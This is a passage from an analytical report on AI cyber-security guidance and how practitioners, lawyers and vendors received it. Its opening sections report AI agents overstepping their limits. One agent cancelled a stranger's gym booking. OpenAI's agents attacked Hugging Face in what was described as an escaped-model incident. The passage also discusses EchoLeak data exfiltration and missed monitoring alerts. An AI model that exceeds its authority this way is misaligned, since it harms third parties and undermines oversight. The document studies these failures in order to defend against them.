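Human approval would have worked better. If OpenClaw had needed Andrew's approval before changing anyone else's booking, he could have refused, and the request would have alerted him to the flaw. The agencies had recommended approval for actions that are hard to reverse, but mainly in a document for organisations, which Andrew had little reason to read before booking a gym class.

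The gym's software supplier could have prevented the incident without knowing about AI agents. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the website displayed limits that the underlying system didn't enforce. A person with some technical skill could have exploited this at any time. The Australian agency's advice to online services is slightly off target here, because it mentions "appropriate authentication processes". Authentication establishes who a user is, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the gym mistook Andrew for someone else. The failure was in authorisation, because the software didn't check whether the booking he was cancelling belonged to him.

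The evidence for this widely publicized case is thin, consisting of what Andrew told ABC News and his agent's messages. Neither Anthropic nor the software supplier had responded to requests for comment. Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack* takes the label in its title from press coverage, not from an official finding.

### What incidents can't show

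Conventional breaches are easier to notice and explain than attacks specific to AI. Anyone can confirm that a database has no password, and using a stolen token leaves a record of which account it opened. If someone had used EchoLeak against a company, the logs might have shown only an employee asking a question and a browser loading a picture. A company with poisoned training data may just think its model is mediocre. None of the seven cases involves poisoning data or extracting a model through its answers, but that is weak evidence that these attacks are rare.

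Breaches can go unreported because the developer never looks for them. Anthropic found its three breaches after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, according to Delinea.

Developers also choose what outsiders can examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the outside review to a short period around the attack. Much of the argument about missed warnings depends on events in May, which the review did not cover, so the only account of them is OpenAI's. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the reviewers' report. Wijk and colleagues say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting reviewers, and that this affected some drafting decisions.

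This selection could work in either direction. A company might hide an agent's misconduct, or it might rather report that than a forgotten password. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers in July to treat OpenAI's first account partly as marketing, since a story about an escaped model advertises the model's abilities. Wijk and colleagues have since confirmed much of what the agents did, which partly answers that objection.

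Seven cases also can't give a rate. They aren't a random sample, because people remember incidents that are large, new or strange. Even if they were, six conventional entries out of seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 42% to almost 100%, at the 95% confidence level.

Hindsight weakens the judgements about prevention, because the alert of 27 June is easy to pick out now that everyone knows what followed. Responders at a company running tens of thousands of agents see many alerts, and a rule that stopped every run at the first odd signal would also stop a lot of harmless work. There is no public figure for how much of that work OpenAI would have lost, so nobody outside the company can say whether the rule would have looked reasonable in June.

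## What practitioners found useful and what they found vague

The best record of practitioners' opinions on AI security guidance comes from the UK, where the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for views on a draft code of practice for AI cyber security between May and August 2024. Although the code is a national document rather than joint guidance, DSIT based it on the 2023 guidelines, as techUK's *Government invites views on interventions to secure Artificial Intelligence* noted, and eight of the code's twelve principles have nearly the same titles as guidelines in that document. Opinions of the draft are therefore indirect evidence about the 2023 text.

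### The UK's call for views

DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) covers 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the individuals, 44% worked in cybersecurity or IT and 20% were academics. Many of the organisations were trade or membership bodies answering for their members. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages describe interested parties, not the whole industry.

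Between 83% and 90% of those who answered supported including each principle. Support was highest for staff awareness and lowest for supply-chain security, but the range is too narrow to show which advice people found useful. Respondents seem to have approved of each principle's subject rather than its wording. "Secure your infrastructure" got 87%, although an inspector would find nothing definite to check under the 2023 guideline of that name. "Document your data, models and prompts" also got 87%, and its 2023 counterpart is the only guideline an inspector could check in full.

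Respondents were more divided when DSIT asked whether the actions in the draft were detailed enough to help improve the security of AI systems. Of 107 respondents, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% didn't know. DSIT later calls the 45% "a majority", although it is less than half. Even among people who said yes, the most common theme in the comments was a need for more detail or for guidance on carrying out the code. DSIT cautions that its themes often rest on a small number of similar comments.

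About 80% of respondents supported DSIT's plan to publish a voluntary code and then turn it into a global standard. Among the 11% who opposed it, some thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately.

Most members who contributed to the response from techUK (2024), a trade body for technology companies, saw no need for a new national code. They wanted the government to encourage companies to apply existing standards to AI first, and then to look for gaps. Their reasoning is close to the agencies' own argument that AI systems are IT systems, but they concluded that a separate document might be unnecessary. They also objected that using the code alongside a planned one for software vendors would take "significant effort". Companies would have to pay for that effort, so they have an interest in fewer codes, but DSIT's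 revisions suggest that their concern about overlap was reasonable.

### How DSIT changed the code

| Part of the code | What DSIT did | DSIT's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Merged three provisions and explained why AI needs dedicated environments | To avoid repetition and add clarity |
| Supply chain | Cut back the provision on software supply chains | To match other frameworks |
| Security updates | Deleted a provision | Other parts of the code covered updates |
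| Staff training | Removed specific time periods | To avoid being too prescriptive |
| Security testing | Cut four provisions to two | Some respondents found them too detailed, and no international framework for such testing existed |
| Hashes | Changed "should" to "shall" for releasing hashes of model components | Respondents asked for it |
| Training data and weights | Added a provision on protecting them | They may be confidential |
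| End of life | Added a thirteenth principle, on transferring and disposing of models and data | Respondents asked for it, and it fits international definitions |

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The change on hashes turned an adapted provision that anyone can check into a requirement for following the code. The code is voluntary, but a developer can't claim to follow it while skipping the hashes.

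Other changes made the code harder to check. DSIT removed the fixed intervals for training, which an inspector could easily have compared with training records. It also refused to add sub-provisions, again to avoid being prescriptive. Instead it commissioned Kainos, a technology company, to write a separate implementation guide, mainly for smaller organisations. According to techUK's *Government responds to call for views on the cyber security*, the guide contains steps to follow and examples.

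Splitting the text into a short code and a guide makes sense if people read both. The code can stay valid as technology changes, and officials can revise the guide more often. DSIT planned to take both documents to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, whose standard David C later used to organise his advice on prompt injection.

More detail wouldn't remove every obstacle. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about cost, 62% expected the code to have financial or other effects on them, though very few gave figures. Some also expected trouble finding people with the right skills.

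### Interviews and surveys

Companies were asking for guidance well before the agencies wrote any. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The interviewers all worked at Microsoft, which sells machine-learning services. Most organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their models and were looking for guidance, although the paper gives the figure as 25 of 28 in one place and 22 of 25 in another. Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning.

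Interest in these attacks didn't always lead to spending, and only six organisations were ready to assign staff to them. One security analyst said that targeted phishing and malware were the main threat and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose data poisoning and none chose flaws in the software components they relied on.

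*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) examined security issues that developers reported in AI projects and found that incompatible software components were the most common. It also found frequent use of pickle, a Python file format whose files can run code when opened. The study argues that existing AI security frameworks overlook many of these problems, but it didn't compare its results with the joint guidance, which has advised developers since 2023 to scan and isolate imported models. The findings support keeping ordinary security advice in AI guidance, though developers can report only the problems they notice.

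A survey of developers who build software on other people's models gives some support to the complaint about vagueness. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), 79% of respondents agreed that vague or absent guidelines hindered their efforts to prevent failures. The instruction "do not use untrusted third-party libraries", for example, leaves readers to decide what "untrusted" means. The 79% figure is limited as evidence of vague security guidance because it combines vague guidelines with missing ones and covers all kinds of AI failure, not just security failures.

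Practitioners disagree about how far existing standards help. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people in industry, three of whom said existing security measures could work for at least part of their AI. It also records the objection that ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, is unsuited to AI because it assesses an organisation at one point in time. Participants said they couldn't assure clients that their AI systems were secure because they had no such assurance from their own suppliers. Telling these companies to apply existing standards first, as techUK's members proposed, would not solve that problem.

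Some developers have worked out controls for themselves. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers who use AI coding assistants, found participants restricting an agent's permissions, writing configuration files to limit its behaviour and reviewing its changes one at a time. These adapt familiar controls, and restricting permissions closely resembles what the six agencies recommended in May 2026. Once the code worked, some participants also asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. This extra check takes little effort, but it relies on the same system that wrote the code. Less experienced participants mostly used none of these measures, so written advice would probably help them most.

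The evidence is weaker on whether people trained in machine learning need different advice from security staff. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals. Security education was significantly associated with concern about attacks on models (p = 0.017), but machine learning education was not (p = 0.101). With six such comparisons, a common correction for multiple testing would require p below about 0.008, so the result for security education would no longer be significant. Kakkad and colleagues also cite earlier interviews at small companies, where practitioners often couldn't distinguish attacks on models from ordinary security threats. If that is typical, practitioners may not be reliable judges of which advice is specific to AI.

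Readiness figures, which are sometimes used to criticise the guidance, do not measure how useful it is. LGA's *Call for views on the cyber security of AI*, a brief for UK local authorities, reports that 81% of respondents to a sector survey named cyber security as the greatest AI risk. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which 37% of organisations had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before using them. An organisation may lack such a process because the advice is poor, because it has no money, or because nobody there has read the advice. None of these surveys or interviews tested the joint guidance by asking people to apply it.

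### Three complaints about the 2023 guidelines

Critics of the 2023 guidelines often combine three complaints that would each need a different remedy: the advice isn't new, it isn't specific, and nobody has to follow it. AppleInsider, a news site about Apple products, made all three in one article. It objected that the advice was common sense without firm action points, called the document a "wish list" without penalties, and expected developers already aware of security to ignore it.

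Chris Hughes made the complaint about lack of novelty most clearly. In TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say*, he argued that the guidelines could help organisations new to AI but weren't very helpful to those "that already have decent security". About half of the document's sentences and bullets are conventional by our count, which is consistent with his argument. But in Dark Reading's *CISA, NCSC Offer a Road Map, Not Rules*, he observed without complaint that the guidelines were "not looking to recreate the wheel" and welcomed the responsibility they place on suppliers.

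In his longer essay, Resilient Cyber's *CISA and NCSC's Take on Secure AI Development*, Hughes praised the advice on supply chains and on keeping an inventory of assets, and picked out the provision that customers should get audit logs at no extra charge. Audit logs are an entirely conventional measure. Hughes values them because suppliers would bear the cost and because even a customer with good security can't investigate an incident without them.

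Hughes also found a practical problem with the advice on supply chains. The agencies ask providers to hold suppliers to the same standards as the providers' own software. But much AI software relies on open-source components, which their maintainers offer free and as is. A provider has no contract with these maintainers and can't make them meet its standards. Hughes recommends that providers find out which open-source components they use and decide whether to keep them.

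Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, told TechFinitive that the agencies seemed to be trying to be more specific but that the guidance was "still pretty vague" about practical action. He was largely right, since five of the 17 headed guidelines contain nothing definite to check. Joseph Carson praised the document's clear definition of what counts as AI. The two opinions are compatible, because a reader can know which systems the advice covers and still not know what to do with them.

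On the third complaint, Hughes told Dark Reading that the guidelines use "should" about 51 times. He expected companies under pressure to sell products quickly to skip anything optional, though he accepted that compulsory rules could burden young companies and slow innovation. The guidelines are voluntary, but making them compulsory wouldn't make them clearer. A law that required "appropriate" access controls would still leave a regulator or court to decide what "appropriate" meant.

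A reader who replied to AppleInsider defended voluntary guidance as a first step until experts agree on what works. That is a good argument against requiring detectors for adversarial inputs, which have failed repeatedly under attack. But experts already agree on hashes and multifactor authentication, so it is a poor reason to keep those voluntary.

All three men worked for companies that sell security products: Hughes for Endor Labs, Thacker for AppOmni and Carson for Delinea. Hughes was also a fellow at CISA, which helped lead work on the guidelines.

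### Reactions to the 2026 advice on agents

Lawyers found much in the May 2026 document that clients could use. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) picks out 16 practices, arranged by stage from design to operation. They include a registry of authorised agents, approval steps for high-risk actions and sandboxes for new agents. The firm advises clients to compare their systems with published threat catalogues, partly to create a "defensible record" that they considered the risks. It also expects the guidance to influence US government purchasing. One proposed federal contract clause would require suppliers to keep relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data, a specific period that an auditor could check.

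A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) emphasises some of the same measures, such as least privilege and separate identities for agents. But the two firms describe the rule about low-risk tasks differently. Crowell & Moring tell clients to begin with such tasks, while A&O Shearman report that organisations should use agents only for them, but also describe expanding gradually from lower-risk work. The agencies' text supports both readings. A company deciding whether to let an agent approve payments next year would get different answers from the two firms.

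Neither firm mentions the advice to compare an agent's "active objectives" with approved ones or to lower its trust score after odd behaviour. All summaries leave things out, but these lawyers chose mostly practices that a client could document.

Security analysts were more interested in the gaps. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* calls the agencies' remarks on immature evaluation methods a "candid admission" that general guidance has limits. It then presents Forrester's own framework, AEGIS, as the missing explanation of how to follow the guidance. AEGIS has 39 controls, including mandatory approval for irreversible actions and a scheme for classifying an agent's intent. Forrester sells advice on using the framework. Its article gives no evidence that the classification scheme detects misbehaviour, and adding controls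 does not solve the problem of immature evaluation methods.

Other companies used the document to sell products. Xage's *Before AI agents capture the keys to the enterprise*, for example, has a table matching the company's products to the agencies' recommendations. The table shows buyers what the products are meant to do, but it isn't an independent test of them.

Press reports differed in emphasis. The Register, in a headline listed by the news aggregator PulseAugur, called agents "too wonky for rapid rollout". CyberScoop had led with the reassuring message that agents need no entirely new security discipline. Both fairly summarise part of the document, but a manager who read only one could come away alarmed or complacent.

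### Advice that nobody can yet test

In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues argue that standards have multiplied faster than ways to check compliance. They write that "reliable tools do not yet exist for many AI-specific attacks" and that experts don't agree on what to test. Existing audit procedures also don't fit risks such as data poisoning and distillation. Some checks, such as testing the infrastructure around a model for ordinary flaws, are simple extensions of existing work, but others, such as checking whether a model's internal behaviour meets stated safety properties, may need research breakthroughs.

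The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better auditing methods seventh in importance. They ranked specifications for expert attack testing second in cost-effectiveness, behind a shared library of security resources. The statement about missing tools comes from the detailed sections, which individual specialists wrote after the group had chosen the priorities, and not from the survey.

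Commercial interests matter more here than they did for the agenda's proposals on secure hardware. The authors disclose that Irregular, where three of them work, could profit if organisations adopted their recommendations on auditing and attack testing. Two of the three own shares in it. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. RAND arranged independent reviews to look for bias. The claim about missing tools is also consistent with the experiments on detectors and prompt-injection filters, whose results don't depend on anyone's sales.

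Gekker and colleagues want standards to specify measurable properties instead of telling companies to "adequately protect" their weights. A standard for monitoring, for example, could set a maximum time to detect an attack and a maximum rate of false alarms. They would rather admit that a property can't yet be measured than pretend to assess it. The lack of a test partly excuses vague advice on detecting adversarial inputs, but auditors have known how to test access controls for decades, so guidance on those could be more specific than "appropriate".

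### Which readers gained most

Nobody has measured what readers did with the joint guidance, so any account of what they found useful or vague is an inference. Small organisations and inexperienced developers probably have the most to gain from conventional security provisions, especially when these come with worked examples, as the UK code does.

Established security teams gain little from reminders about passwords. Provisions that adapt security practice to AI, such as isolating model files and restricting what an agent can do, are more useful to them, although some experienced developers had already come up with similar measures. Customers and their lawyers benefit from provisions that require suppliers to hand something over or keep a record, such as audit logs, published hashes and registers of agents, and they care little whether the advice is new.

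Model developers are the main audience for the AI-specific provisions but have received the least usable help with them. One engineer told Siva Kumar and colleagues in 2020 that no system could be immune to manipulation, but reported needing to know a system's expected performance under attack and the worst possible outcome. The joint guidance still doesn't tell developers how to work out either.
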